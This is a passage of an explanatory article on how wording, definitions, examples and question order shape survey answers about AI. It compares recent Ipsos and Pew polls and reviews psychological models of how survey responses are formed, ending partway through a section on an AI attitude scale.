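# How examples, definitions and question order shape what people say about AI

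## What AI attitude surveys ask, and why their answers differ

Surveys of attitudes towards artificial intelligence (AI) ask members of the public what they think of the technology, how they feel about it and what they expect it to do. In psychology, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a dislike of self-driving cars. Polling companies, research institutes and academics run these surveys. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) links the growing use of these surveys to calls to give the public a say in how AI is developed and governed. Its review of 44 papers with public surveys on AI found Western assumptions in the survey designs and uneven reporting of methods.

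"AI" is hard to ask about because the word covers spam filters, chatbots, weapons and machines that nobody has built yet, so respondents have to interpret it before answering. Survey researchers have known for decades that a question's wording, its examples and the questions before it all affect the answer. A context effect is a change in answers caused by what surrounds the question rather than by a change in the thing asked about. For example, people might sound more worried about AI just after a question on job losses.

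A review by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes public sentiment as mixed, with expectations perhaps leaning towards concern (GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*). Two American polls from 2025 show how much the word "mixed" can leave out.

### Two American polls from 2025

In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 74 whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks"; 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. In June, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, 10% said more excited than concerned, and 38% said equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026)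 reports similar answers to the same question a year later, with 52% more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both.

Pollsters call the overall percentages for a question its topline. Going by toplines alone, Americans are either evenly split about AI or worried by five to one, depending on the poll.

Timing and age do little to explain the gap. Pew's concern figure had been 51% in August 2024, so a large swing in the ten weeks between the two polls is unlikely. Ipsos left out people aged 75 and over, but in McClain and Park's 2025 figures by age, at least 47% of every group were more concerned than excited, and at most 15% were more excited than concerned. The Ipsos sample was not unusually cheerful either, since 64% of its American respondents agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous and only 38% agreed that they made them excited.

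That leaves the questions, which differ in at least four ways.

| | Ipsos | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Products and services that use AI | The increased use of AI in daily life |
| Dimension | Benefits against drawbacks | Concern against excitement |
| Answers on offer | Agreement or disagreement with one statement | More concerned, more excited, or equally both |
| Text before the question | No definition printed with the statement | A definition with two examples, then a question on how much the person had heard or read about AI |
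| US result | 42% agree, 41% disagree | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |

One difference between AI attitude surveys is what they ask about. Some ask about AI products, which people open, buy or talk to and tend to judge by whether they work. Others ask about the increased use of AI in daily life, which includes what employers, schools and strangers do with it. Someone content with the present amount of AI could still worry about more of it.

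The dimension matters too, because the two answers don't contradict each other. A patient who agrees to an operation presumably thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and may well be more concerned than excited on the way to the hospital. One person could give the favourable answer to Ipsos and the worried answer to Pew without any change of mind. The nervousness figure is useful here, since the object, the format and the respondents stayed the same while the dimension moved from benefits to feelings. A near tie became 64% nervous against 38% excited. (The comparison is a bit rough. Nervousness and excitement were separate statements, and a respondent could agree with both.)

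Pew offered a middle position, and 38% of respondents chose it. Middle positions are popular when polls include them. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* (2019) describes an experiment in which one group had to choose whether President Trump or Democratic congressional leaders should take the lead on the nation's problems. A second group could also answer "both", and 54% did. Without a middle option in the AI question, the 38% would have had to respond some other way. If all of them had picked excitement, the result would have been 50% to 48%, close to the Ipsos split. There is no reason to expect that they all would have, but the calculation shows how much the middle option could affect the result.

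The Ipsos format has a different weakness, acquiescence bias, which is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Pew Research Center's methods guide, *Writing Survey Questions*, recommends offering a choice between alternative statements instead. The Ipsos statement favours AI, so the bias would have pushed up the 42%, but it would also have pushed up the 64% who said they were nervous.

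A third poll falls between the two. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,128 American citizens. Like Ipsos, it asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, but it asked about those "of AI for society" and included "about equal" and "don't know" among the answers. A quarter said the benefits were greater, 36% said the drawbacks were, 20% called them equal and 19% didn't know. Subtracting unfavourable answers from favourable ones gives plus 1 for Ipsos, minus 11 for YouGov and minus 40 for Pew. Pew's June survey also asked people to rate AI's benefits and risks for society separately, and 25% rated the benefits high or very high, while 57% rated the risks that way. So mentioning benefits does not by itself produce an even split. Whether people are weighing products or society seems to matter a lot. But any two of these polls differ in more than one way, so comparing their overall results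 can't show how much each difference contributes to the 41-point gap between Ipsos and Pew.

### The definition in front of Pew's question

A definition in a survey explains what a word covers. Pew gave its respondents one before asking them anything about AI. It described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gave two examples, "recognizing speech or pictures". Pew then asked how much respondents had heard or read about AI, and after that asked about their concern and excitement.

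Examples like these supply exemplars, which are particular cases that people may have in mind when judging a whole category, as they may think of ChatGPT when judging AI. Recognising speech suggests a phone that takes dictation or a speaker that plays a song on request. Recognising pictures suggests software that sorts holiday photos or unlocks a phone by its owner's face and, for some people, perhaps police cameras. Most of these cases are mild and familiar. The two examples leave out programs that write text or make pictures, self-driving cars, software that screens job applicants, autonomous weapons and any future machine that could do most of what people do. Respondents can still think of these. The phrase about tasks that humans typically do might even bring replaced workers to mind, and the question about what people have heard or read might remind them of the news.

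The most conspicuous omission from Pew's examples is the chatbot. Pew used the same two examples in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, when the definition was part of the concern question and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". Since then, chatbots have become the form of AI that many people deal with directly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults used them in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Pew's August 2024 questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2024) does name ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but only near the end, well after respondents had given their overall view of AI and after the questions on jobs, trust and regulation.

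Pew may have since dropped the definition. The questions that Pew Research Center (2026) has released from its June 2026 survey start with concern and excitement and show no definition before that, though Pew has not released every question. If Pew did drop the definition, the nearly unchanged result would suggest that those two examples had little effect on answers to this question. The evidence would be weak, because a year of news and new products came between the two surveys.

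When a survey doesn't define AI, respondents use their own definition, which can be narrow. Gallup, an American polling company, ran a web survey of nearly 4,000 adults in late 2024 that defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Asked whether they had used a product with AI in the past week, 36% said yes, 50% said no and the rest weren't sure. Gallup also asked about six ordinary products that contain AI, including navigation apps, weather forecasts and streaming services. In the past week, 99% had used at least one of them and 83% had used at least four. Even with that definition, most respondents evidently didn't think of these products as AI.

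Answers about "products and services using artificial intelligence" in the Ipsos survey depend on which products respondents think use AI. In the survey, 66% of Americans said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 44% said they knew which types of products and services use it.

### How pollsters test a question

Comparing two polls can suggest that wording affected the answers, but confirming it takes an experiment. The standard method is the split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people in one sample to different versions of a question. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the version. In January 2019, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether plenty of jobs were available where they lived, and the other half whether plenty of "good jobs"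 were. In the first group, 60% said yes, compared with 48% in the second.

A test of the definition would work the same way. Half the sample would read a definition that mentions recognising speech and pictures, the other half would read one that mentions writing essays or no definition at all, and everyone would then get the same question about concern. Pew randomly split its June 2025 sample between two forms, but it used them to ask about different uses of AI, such as forecasting the weather on one form and choosing jurors on the other. This gave each respondent a shorter list but did not test the effect of the definition.

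Pollsters test question order the same way. Pew Research Center reports that in December 2008, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they had just rated President George W. Bush, compared with 78% when that question did not come immediately before.

An experimenter who adds words to a question should know whether they supply an example or argue for a side. "AI, such as ChatGPT" supplies an example. "AI, which could cost millions of people their jobs" gives a reason to object. Pew's guide has an older case of each. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample which should be the bigger priority for President Bush, domestic policy or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, the question said "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", and 52% chose it. This wording replaced a broad category with one vivid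 case, without giving a reason to prioritise it. In January 2003, 68% favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but support was 43% when the question added an argument against it, that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

Mentioning casualties and changing the example both moved answers a long way, but the two shifts should be interpreted differently. A drop in support after a mention of casualties shows that people respond to a harm, which a politician might reasonably want to know. A shift after a change of example may mean that people are now judging something else. Some wordings both give an example and argue a position: "AI, such as weapons that choose their own targets" names a real use of AI and makes a fairly obvious case against it. Pew's examples, speech and pictures, are hardly advocacy, but they aren't neutral, because they still give some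 uses of AI more weight than others.

The margin of error that pollsters publish covers sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who is surveyed, and includes none of these effects. For a share $p$ in a simple random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 5,023 respondents and a share of one half, this comes to 1.4 percentage points. Pew gives 1.6 because weighting a sample to match the population reduces precision somewhat. Ipsos gives 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000. Surveying four times as many people would halve the sampling error but would not reduce error from the question itself. If the share is 12 points lower for "good jobs" than for "jobs" in a sample of a thousand, the gap should be about the same in a sample of a million.

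Calling this second thing an error assumes there is a correct answer that a better question would have found. Researchers disagree about whether there is one for "AI". *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, a 2025 survey study, suggests that people who worry about AI making decisions may be imagining an autonomous general intelligence rather than the statistical models now in use. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven compares the Ipsos and Pew results and concludes that respondents were judging different things under the same name.

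One view is that people have no settled opinion about AI, so when asked they form one from whatever comes to mind. An example may pull that opinion towards itself (assimilation) or serve as a standard that pushes it away (contrast). If so, the questionnaires produced both the 42% and the 50%. A second view is that people do have opinions about AI, though untidy ones, and that careful polling measures them. Ipsos and Pew would then have measured two real things, a judgment of usefulness and a feeling of unease, with some distortion in each. A third view is that an opinion about "AI" means little until somebody names the use. In that case, a legislator could not learn from either poll whether people would accept software that reads X-rays, or software that decides who gets a loan.

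## The view that answers are built from whatever comes to mind

Since the 1980s, a number of psychologists and political scientists have argued that people more often form an opinion when asked, using the thoughts that come to mind most easily, than report one they already had. Most opinion research assumes that respondents already have an opinion and that the question measures it. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, take the argument furthest. They argue that people rating their satisfaction with life form a judgment on the spot from whatever information is accessible, meaning that it comes readily to mind, rather than consulting a stable inner state. Some facts are accessible nearly all the time, as a chronic illness might be for the person who has it, while others are accessible for a few minutes because a news story or an earlier question has just brought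 them to mind.

If people improvise when they judge their own lives, which they know better than anything else, they presumably improvise about AI too.

### Four steps from question to answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the available answers.

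A respondent answering Pew's question about the increased use of AI in daily life first decides what the phrase covers, perhaps chatbots and cameras in shops. A few things then come to mind, such as a chatbot that helped with a tax form and a cousin who lost a translation job. She weighs them against each other, which requires some sense of how much worry is normal. Finally, she has to choose between more concerned, more excited and equally both, even if none of these quite matches her view.

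Tourangeau and Rasinski believe that attitudes exist as networks of beliefs, memories, images and feelings in long-term memory. In an interview, people retrieve only a sample of the network, and the sample contains too much of what is easy to recall, which may not be what matters most to them. Their answers can therefore vary even when the attitude is stable. Earlier questions can also interfere with every step of answering.

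Earlier questions most visibly change how people interpret a later one when its topic is obscure. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, a little-known bill in the American Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favoured it and 62.5% said they didn't know. When a block of questions about inflation came just before, 27.5% favoured it and 55% didn't know, apparently because some people now thought the bill was meant to fight inflation. The inflation questions had no such effect when they were scattered through the questionnaire (8.8% in favour). In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was. A definition of AI could likewise keep nearby questions from changing how people interpret a question about AI, but it would also add examples of its own.

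On a familiar issue such as abortion, earlier questions seem to affect what comes to mind. People who had answered four questions on women's rights were more supportive of legal abortion than people who had answered four on traditional values, and those who had answered neutral questions fell in between. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected this effect only among people with mixed views, because committed supporters would have thought of women's rights anyway and committed opponents don't connect women's rights with abortion.

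An earlier question can also suggest a rule for answering a later one. In a Cold War experiment, roughly half of Americans said reporters from Communist countries should be allowed to work in the United States when asked this first. Nearly three quarters agreed when they had first been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, a question that brings fair treatment to mind. At the last step, people may adjust an answer to look consistent with their earlier ones or, after a run of answers on one side, to look moderate.

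### Why one person gives different answers

In January and June 1980, the same Americans answered the same survey questions, including one on relations with Russia and one on government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, when chance alone would have produced about 30%. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, treat this inconsistency as normal. On their account, most people have several conflicting opinions on an issue.

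In May 1987, one of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government services because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and said nothing about schools. Zaller and Feldman call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that people answer by averaging the ones that are salient at that moment. They also assume that which considerations are salient is partly a matter of chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to be.

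Suppose 80% of a woman's considerations favour one side of an issue, and she answers from a single consideration that comes to mind at random. The probability that she gives the same answer in two interviews is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so she will contradict herself about a third of the time without changing her mind. If she instead thinks of three considerations and goes with the majority, she will choose the side she generally favours with probability $0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$, and the chance of two matching answers rises to about 0.81. This would explain why well-informed people, who have more considerations to draw on, give steadier answers. Her answers also have a stable average over many interviews, even though any single answer is a poor guide to it.

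Zaller and Feldman tested the theory using interviews with 457 people in May 1987 and with 360 of them again in June. Interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and asked people what came to mind. Between 36% and 48% of people, depending on the issue, showed some conflict or ambivalence when asked for their thoughts just after answering. About 75% did when asked before answering, so that they had to think about both sides first.

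Among people who explained their answers afterwards, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all supported the same side gave the same answer in both months, compared with 50% to 59% of those whose remarks were evenly split. The evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 members each, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. The conflict mostly appeared between interviews, and mixed remarks within a single interview predicted almost nothing about later changes of answer. This suggests that people like the teacher don't notice that they disagree with themselves.

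Thinking before answering did not make well-informed people's answers more stable from one month to the next, and it made less-informed people's answers less stable. This contradicts the prediction that if answers are unreliable because people think of too little, making them think more should steady their answers. Zaller and Feldman suspect two causes. Their two groups had different chances to say "no interest", which spoils the comparison. Asking for reasons may also bring up arguments at the expense of feelings, giving people a larger but more lopsided sample of considerations. Researchers therefore can't assume that having people stop to think brings their answers closer to their real opinions.

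The theory implies that mentioning ChatGPT in a question about AI both clarifies what AI means and brings particular reasons to mind, such as that ChatGPT saves time or that it makes things up. Mentioning self-driving cars would bring different reasons to mind.

### When an example pulls a judgment and when it pushes

An example can move people's answers towards it or away from it. If people simply averaged whatever came to mind, only the first would happen. Schwarz and Bless (1991) proposed the inclusion/exclusion model in *Constructing reality and its alternatives* to explain both effects.

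They argue that to judge anything, people need a mental picture of the target (the thing they are judging) and a picture of some standard to compare it with. People build both on the spot from the information that comes to mind most easily. An example that becomes part of the picture of the target moves the judgment towards itself (assimilation), while one that becomes part of the standard moves the judgment away (contrast). Either effect appears only if the example is more extreme than what was already in the picture.

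Suppose someone has just read about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice. If she is then asked about AI in general, she can count the chatbot as part of AI, which makes AI look worse. If she is instead asked about the navigation app on her phone, the chatbot isn't part of the app, but she can still compare the two, which makes the app look rather good.

Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, describe three checks that people tacitly apply to whatever comes to mind:

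- Is it on my mind only because of some irrelevant influence?
- Does it belong to the thing I am judging?
- Is it appropriate to use it here, or would I be repeating myself?

People include information in their picture of the target if it passes all three checks. Otherwise they leave it out, and may use it in the standard they compare the target with. They include information by default, because leaving it out takes a reason and some effort. Thoughts prompted by survey questions tend to pass the first check easily, because respondents experience them as their own and assume that neighbouring questions belong together.

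The width of the category matters most for the second check. "Politicians" can include any politician, crooked or honest, but "Bill Clinton" includes only one man. A wide category should therefore produce assimilation and a narrow one contrast. Variety within a category has the same effect as width, because people accept an unusual member more readily in a mixed group than in a uniform one. "AI" is a very wide and varied category, so the model predicts that most examples will pull opinions of AI towards themselves. When a question about one AI product follows a mention of another, the model predicts that the example will push opinions of the product away from itself. Testing whether the conduct of one AI system affects opinions of all the others requires evidence about AI specifically.

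Besides width, how people classify an example can change its effect. In one series of experiments, first-year students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years and then rated their present lives. Good memories raised the ratings and bad ones lowered them. When the researchers added a few words to the instructions pointing out that these two years were before the students came to university, the effect reversed, presumably because the events now belonged to a finished period. In another experiment, people picked television shows from the same list and rated television in general. Their ratings moved towards the shows if they had picked them as typically good or bad, and away from the shows if they had picked them as atypical.

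Schwarz and Bless also manipulated inclusion directly, with a knowledge question about Richard von Weizsäcker, the widely respected president of West Germany at the time. Some participants had to name the party he had belonged to for more than 20 years, the Christian Democrats. Others had to name the office that set him apart from party politics, and a control group got neither question. Each participant then rated the politicians of one party from 1 to 11. Christian Democrats scored 5.2 in the control group, 6.5 after the party question and 3.4 after the question about his office.

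Ratings of the rival Social Democrats hardly changed (6.3, 6.3 and 6.2). If people had used von Weizsäcker as a standard for politicians generally, those ratings should have fallen too. Schwarz and Bless conclude that people had only left him out when they judged his own party, which then had one fewer admirable member. They think an exemplar becomes a standard only if people have thought about it in terms of the quality they are judging. They cite an experiment in which people rated how typical wine, coffee and milk are of Germany. The drinks scored a point higher after a question about how often Germans drink vodka than after the same question about beer (5.4 against 4.4). When the earlier question was about calories, it made no difference which drink it mentioned. By this logic, a survey question about how much electricity a chatbot uses may bring the chatbot to mind without making it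 a standard of honesty.

### The scandal experiment

Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, tested the effect of category width using the Barschel affair, a West German political scandal that they compare to Watergate. The study, published in a psychology journal in 1992, had 32 participants, all students at the University of Mannheim. They were chosen because they had reported no party preference in an earlier study. The politicians involved in the scandal were Christian Democrats, so party loyalty could have affected the result.

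Half of the students began by writing down the names of politicians involved in the scandal, and the other half did this at the end. Everyone rated the trustworthiness of West German politicians in general and of three specific politicians who had no part in the scandal, on a scale from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 11 (very trustworthy). Half rated politicians in general first and half rated the three individuals first, which made four groups of eight.

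| Order of ratings | What students rated | Scandal question last | Scandal question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, then specific | First: politicians in general | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | Second: three specific politicians | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Specific, then general | First: three specific politicians | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| | Second: politicians in general | 4.1 | 5.5 |

The first ratings matched the model's predictions. Recalling the culprits lowered trust in politicians in general by 1.6 points, because people counted the culprits as part of that group. It raised trust in the three individuals by 0.7 points, because they looked decent compared with the culprits.

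The second ratings moved in the same direction as the first. Students who had marked down politicians in general also gave the three individuals slightly lower marks, 3.5 against 4.0, though a difference that small could easily be chance. Students who had rated the individuals favourably went on to give politicians in general 5.5, against 4.1 without the scandal question. The same reminder of the scandal therefore left trust in politicians in general 1.6 points lower when students rated them first, and 1.4 points higher when students rated the three individuals first. Two newspapers that each commissioned a different version could have reported opposite effects of scandals on trust.

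However, each group had only eight students. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.6-point drop, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 0.05 to 3.15 points, so the true drop could be negligible or very large. The 0.7-point rise misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08 rather than p < .05). The difference between the two effects, which is what the model is about, is better supported (p < .008).

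The test statistics for the first ratings are also closer together than expected. With equal groups and a common estimate of the spread, the test statistic grows with the square of the difference, so the statistic for the 0.7-point rise should be about a fifth of the one for the 1.6-point drop. The article gives 3.60 for the rise and 4.45 for the drop. Part of the discrepancy may arise because each student's rating of the individuals was an average of three marks, which probably varied less than a single mark. Still, the evidence for contrast is clearly the weaker half of the result, although Schwarz and Bless's 2007 chapter describes both halves as confirmed.

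Bless and Schwarz list conditions under which the pattern should change. Strong partisans might dismiss a crook in their own party as atypical. Someone who already dislikes a politician might group him with the culprits. A scandal should hurt unknown politicians, because people would have to judge them from their idea of politicians in general. This last point could matter for AI, where many products are unfamiliar. A scandal about one chatbot might help a rival that people know and hurt one they have never heard of.

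### How other examples dilute the effect

An exemplar should matter less when people have plenty of others in mind. Schwarz and Bless call this the set-size principle, and simple averaging shows how it works. If someone has $n$ examples in mind with an average rating of $m$, and a questionnaire adds $k$ examples with an average rating of $x$, then the new average is

$$\frac{nm + kx}{n + k}.$$

To take invented numbers, suppose one respondent can think of four examples of AI, which she rates 6 out of 10 on average. A questionnaire reminds her of two more, which she rates 2. Her average falls to $(4 \times 6 + 2 \times 2)/6 = 4.67$. A second respondent starts with ten examples, also averaging 6, and gets the same two reminders. His average falls only to $(10 \times 6 + 2 \times 2)/12 = 5.33$. They held the same opinion of AI beforehand and feel the same about the two additions, but her answer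 drops by 1.33 points and his by 0.67. (Real people don't weigh everything equally. An example that the questionnaire has just mentioned probably counts for more than one they dimly remember.)

Some of the evidence comes from a survey that asked German adults about their marriages and their lives in general. When the question about life in general came first, the two answers had a correlation of .32, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the marriage question came first, the correlation was .67. Squaring these figures shows that the answers shared about 10% of their variation in the first case and about 45% in the second. The marriage question had brought marriage to mind, so people took it into account when they judged their lives. When questions about work and leisure were asked along with the one on marriage, the correlation was .43, as one would expect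 if people were then thinking about work and leisure as well.

Another version of the survey illustrates the third check. The interviewer said there would be two related questions, one about happiness with marriage and one about happiness with life in general. The marriage question still came first, but the correlation between the answers was only .18. People seem to have taken the second question to be about the rest of their lives, because they had already reported on their marriages. The correlation was almost the same, .20, in a version that explicitly asked about other aspects of life. A question about "AI in general" that follows several about chatbots is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean all AI or all AI except chatbots.

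Context can also change individual answers a lot without moving the average much. Thinking about marriage made happily married people rate their lives higher and unhappily married people rate them lower. In a sample with the right balance of the two, the shifts would cancel out. Similarly, an example of AI that half the public loves and half hates could leave overall support unchanged while changing who counts as a supporter.

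In *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, Bless, Igou and colleagues (2000) tested the set-size principle on politicians again, with 125 students. Thinking of one untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in specific ones, as in the scandal experiment. Both effects shrank when the students also thought of other politicians. This supports the earlier result with about four times as many people, although Bless and Schwarz worked on both studies.

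One election study found that earlier questions had less influence on political judgments as polling day approached, presumably because the campaign had given people more to think about. If judgments about AI work the same way, examples in questionnaires should influence answers less as people get to know more kinds of AI. Using AI more might not be enough, because a person who uses one chatbot every day still has only one example that comes easily to mind.

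### How well the evidence holds up

Later work on scandals gives the model mixed support. Halmburger, Baumert and Rothmund ran four experiments in Germany with invented newspaper reports about a politician who had broken the law, through either child pornography or financial fraud. In the three experiments that asked readers to rate the culprit, the reports lowered ratings of the culprit's integrity, benevolence and even competence. The reports lowered trust in politicians in general less consistently. They did so directly in one experiment, which didn't ask readers to rate the culprit. In two experiments that did ask, they did so only indirectly, by lowering trust in the culprit, and readers who trusted the culprit less also tended to trust politicians in general less.

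As Halmburger and colleagues say, this is consistent with the inclusion/exclusion model. Rating the culprit separately may have set him apart from his colleagues, or readers may have felt they had already dealt with him. But the model would also have fit a direct drop in all four experiments, or a rise in trust if people had seen the culprit as an exception. Because it can fit any result after the fact, tests of it need to specify the direction of the effect beforehand. In the von Weizsäcker experiment, the researchers did this by choosing which question would include him and which would exclude him. An equivalent test for AI would describe the same system to one group as a typical example of AI and to another as an exception.

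The evidence on life satisfaction is a bigger problem, at least for Schwarz and Strack's claim that context has pronounced effects. Schimmack and Oishi (2005), in *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgements*, meta-analysed the available studies of item order. On his blog, Replication Index, Schimmack summarises the result as a small effect of earlier questions, with no consistent pattern across studies. He writes that the large effects came from a few studies by Schwarz and Strack, and that other researchers found much weaker ones. Schimmack is an outspoken critic, but independent evidence is consistent with his summary. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* reports data from people who rated their lives more than once, both over several years and within a single interview. The topics that came up during the interview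 had only small effects on the final rating.

The jump from .32 to .67 therefore looks more like the upper end of what question order can do than a typical case. Even Tourangeau and Rasinski, who collected many context effects, reported in 1988 that some had failed to replicate and others had reversed. They concluded that whether people reject an accessible thought or are swayed by it depends on variables that nobody had fully identified.

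Small context effects on answers about life satisfaction don't imply small effects on answers about AI. People know a great deal about their own lives, and most of it is accessible whatever the interviewer has just mentioned, so by the set-size principle a reminder should have little influence. Tourangeau and Rasinski likewise expect context to matter most when an issue is unfamiliar, people have mixed beliefs about it and the judgment has many sides, which describes AI better than marriage.

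Earlier questions may especially affect people with mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman describe experiments in which earlier questions changed the answers only of people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also considered it very important. These people's answers moved by 19 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending. For AI, the natural group to look at would be the 38% of Americans who told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited about it, though some of them may just not care very much.

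Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still defends the idea that people answer from a sample of considerations. But he thinks his 1992 book made too much of the opinions this idea explains best, the policy positions that people pick up from political leaders and repeat to interviewers. Partisans often repeat such positions without giving them much weight when they vote. The book also neglected opinions that leaders can't easily shape and that may not appear in polls at all. In 1963, for instance, President Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. He acted on this belief even though polls showed no commitment that deep, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right. People could have similar convictions about AI, perhaps about machines that decide who goes to prison, that didn't come from any example in a questionnaire and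 that a question about "AI" might never bring out.

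## The view that people hold real opinions and careful polling recovers them

A poll measures the opinion of a population, so it can still be accurate when individuals contradict themselves from one month to the next. If one person moves from support to opposition while another moves the other way, the overall percentages stay the same. Defenders of careful polling therefore think its results are accurate enough to guide a government.

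In *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?*, the political scientist Benjamin Page defends this position against George Bishop, whose book *The Illusion of Public Opinion* documents polls that went wrong. Page praises Bishop's catalogue of errors but denies that it shows public preferences are imaginary or unmeasurable. He argues that even on obscure issues, well-designed questions generally reveal coherent collective preferences that fit people's basic interests and values.

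Page had gathered much of the evidence for this two decades earlier. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. On 58% of them, the result never changed by as much as 6 percentage points, about the smallest change they could distinguish from sampling error. Opinion swung back and forth on only 18% of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to check. When opinion did change, there was usually an obvious reason, such as a recession that made people less willing to pay for the space programme. If people answered at random, the totals would also be steady, but they would always be near an even split. The real totals range from even splits to lopsided majorities.

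### Three methods and the errors they remove

Careful pollsters often randomise the order of questions, or of the answer options, for each respondent. Suppose a question about AI weapons makes people gloomier about AI in medicine when they are asked about it next. If the order is random, only some respondents get the weapons question first, so it affects only some of the answers about medicine.

Pollsters measure change by repeating a question word for word. If one wording produces answers 5 points more favorable to AI than another would, it presumably does so every year, so the error cancels out when they subtract one year's figure from the next.

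Researchers who build attitude scales ask people to react to many statements and average their responses. A respondent may misread one statement or dislike a word in another. Averaging partly cancels out these effects, so the score better reflects what the statements have in common.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Page and Shapiro explain the stability of collective opinion by the same sort of cancellation, across people instead of across statements. Their argument is easiest to see with a little algebra. Write person $i$'s answer on a numerical scale as

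$$y_i = a_i + e_i + b,$$

where $a_i$ is her lasting opinion, $e_i$ is her personal error that day, and $b$ is any push that the questionnaire gives to everyone. The average over $n$ people is

$$\bar{y} = \bar{a} + \bar{e} + b.$$

If the personal errors are independent and average zero in the population, $\bar{e}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but $b$ stays the same however many people are polled. Personal errors of about 2 points on a ten-point scale would leave a typical error of only 0.06 in the average of 1,000 people, plus whatever $b$ adds.

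If one respondent happens to read about a self-driving car crash before taking the survey, the effect on their answer belongs in $e_i$. If the survey's definition of AI mentions the same crash, every respondent reads about it, so the effect belongs in $b$. People will react differently, so $b$ is the average reaction. Shuffling the questions helps because it moves part of $b$ into $e_i$, but pollsters rarely vary the definition between respondents.

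Page and Shapiro also appeal to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each of 1,001 people has a 55% chance of judging a claim correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. A misleading example that lowers everyone's chance to 45% makes the majority wrong just as reliably.

Even random mistakes don't fully cancel out on yes-or-no questions. Suppose 80% of people favour a policy and everyone has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. The poll will find $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ in favour, because more supporters than opponents will answer wrongly. It still shows a majority, but understates its size. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus likewise notes that the aggregation argument depends on how individual preferences are distributed. He finds little direct evidence that adding up opinions improves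 them in practice. He worries more that political knowledge is scarce and unevenly spread, so polls can reflect some groups' views more than others'.

In his reply to Page, *Rational Public Opinion or its Manufacture?*, Bishop argues that errors don't cancel when the form, wording and context of questions vary from survey to survey. Identical wording doesn't fully solve the problem either, because events can change what people take the same words to mean, as ChatGPT may have done for "AI". Bishop adds that few pollsters outside elite academic centres work as carefully as Page does. GovAI's figures on AI surveys give him some support. Of 112 studies whose sampling it reports on, 18% drew probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

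### A scale for attitudes to AI

Polls usually measure general opinion of AI with a single question. Psychologists have built longer scales, and Schepman and Rodway describe one in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They wrote 16 favourable statements, such as that AI is exciting, and 16 unfavourable ones, such as that organisations use it unethically. In May 2019, they asked 99 British adults, nearly all of them in work, to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. All the participants first read that AI meant "devices that can perform tasks that would usually require human intelligence", and that these could be computers, robots or other hardware, possibly with sensors or cameras.

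Schepman and Rodway dropped seven statements that barely correlated with the others. They then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and dropped five more that fitted neither of the two groups or fitted both. This left two subscales, one with twelve favourable statements and one with eight unfavourable statements.

Their reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was .88 for the favourable subscale and .83 for the unfavourable one, where 1 would be perfect and researchers commonly accept anything above .7. For $k$ statements with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, alpha is roughly

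$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}.$$

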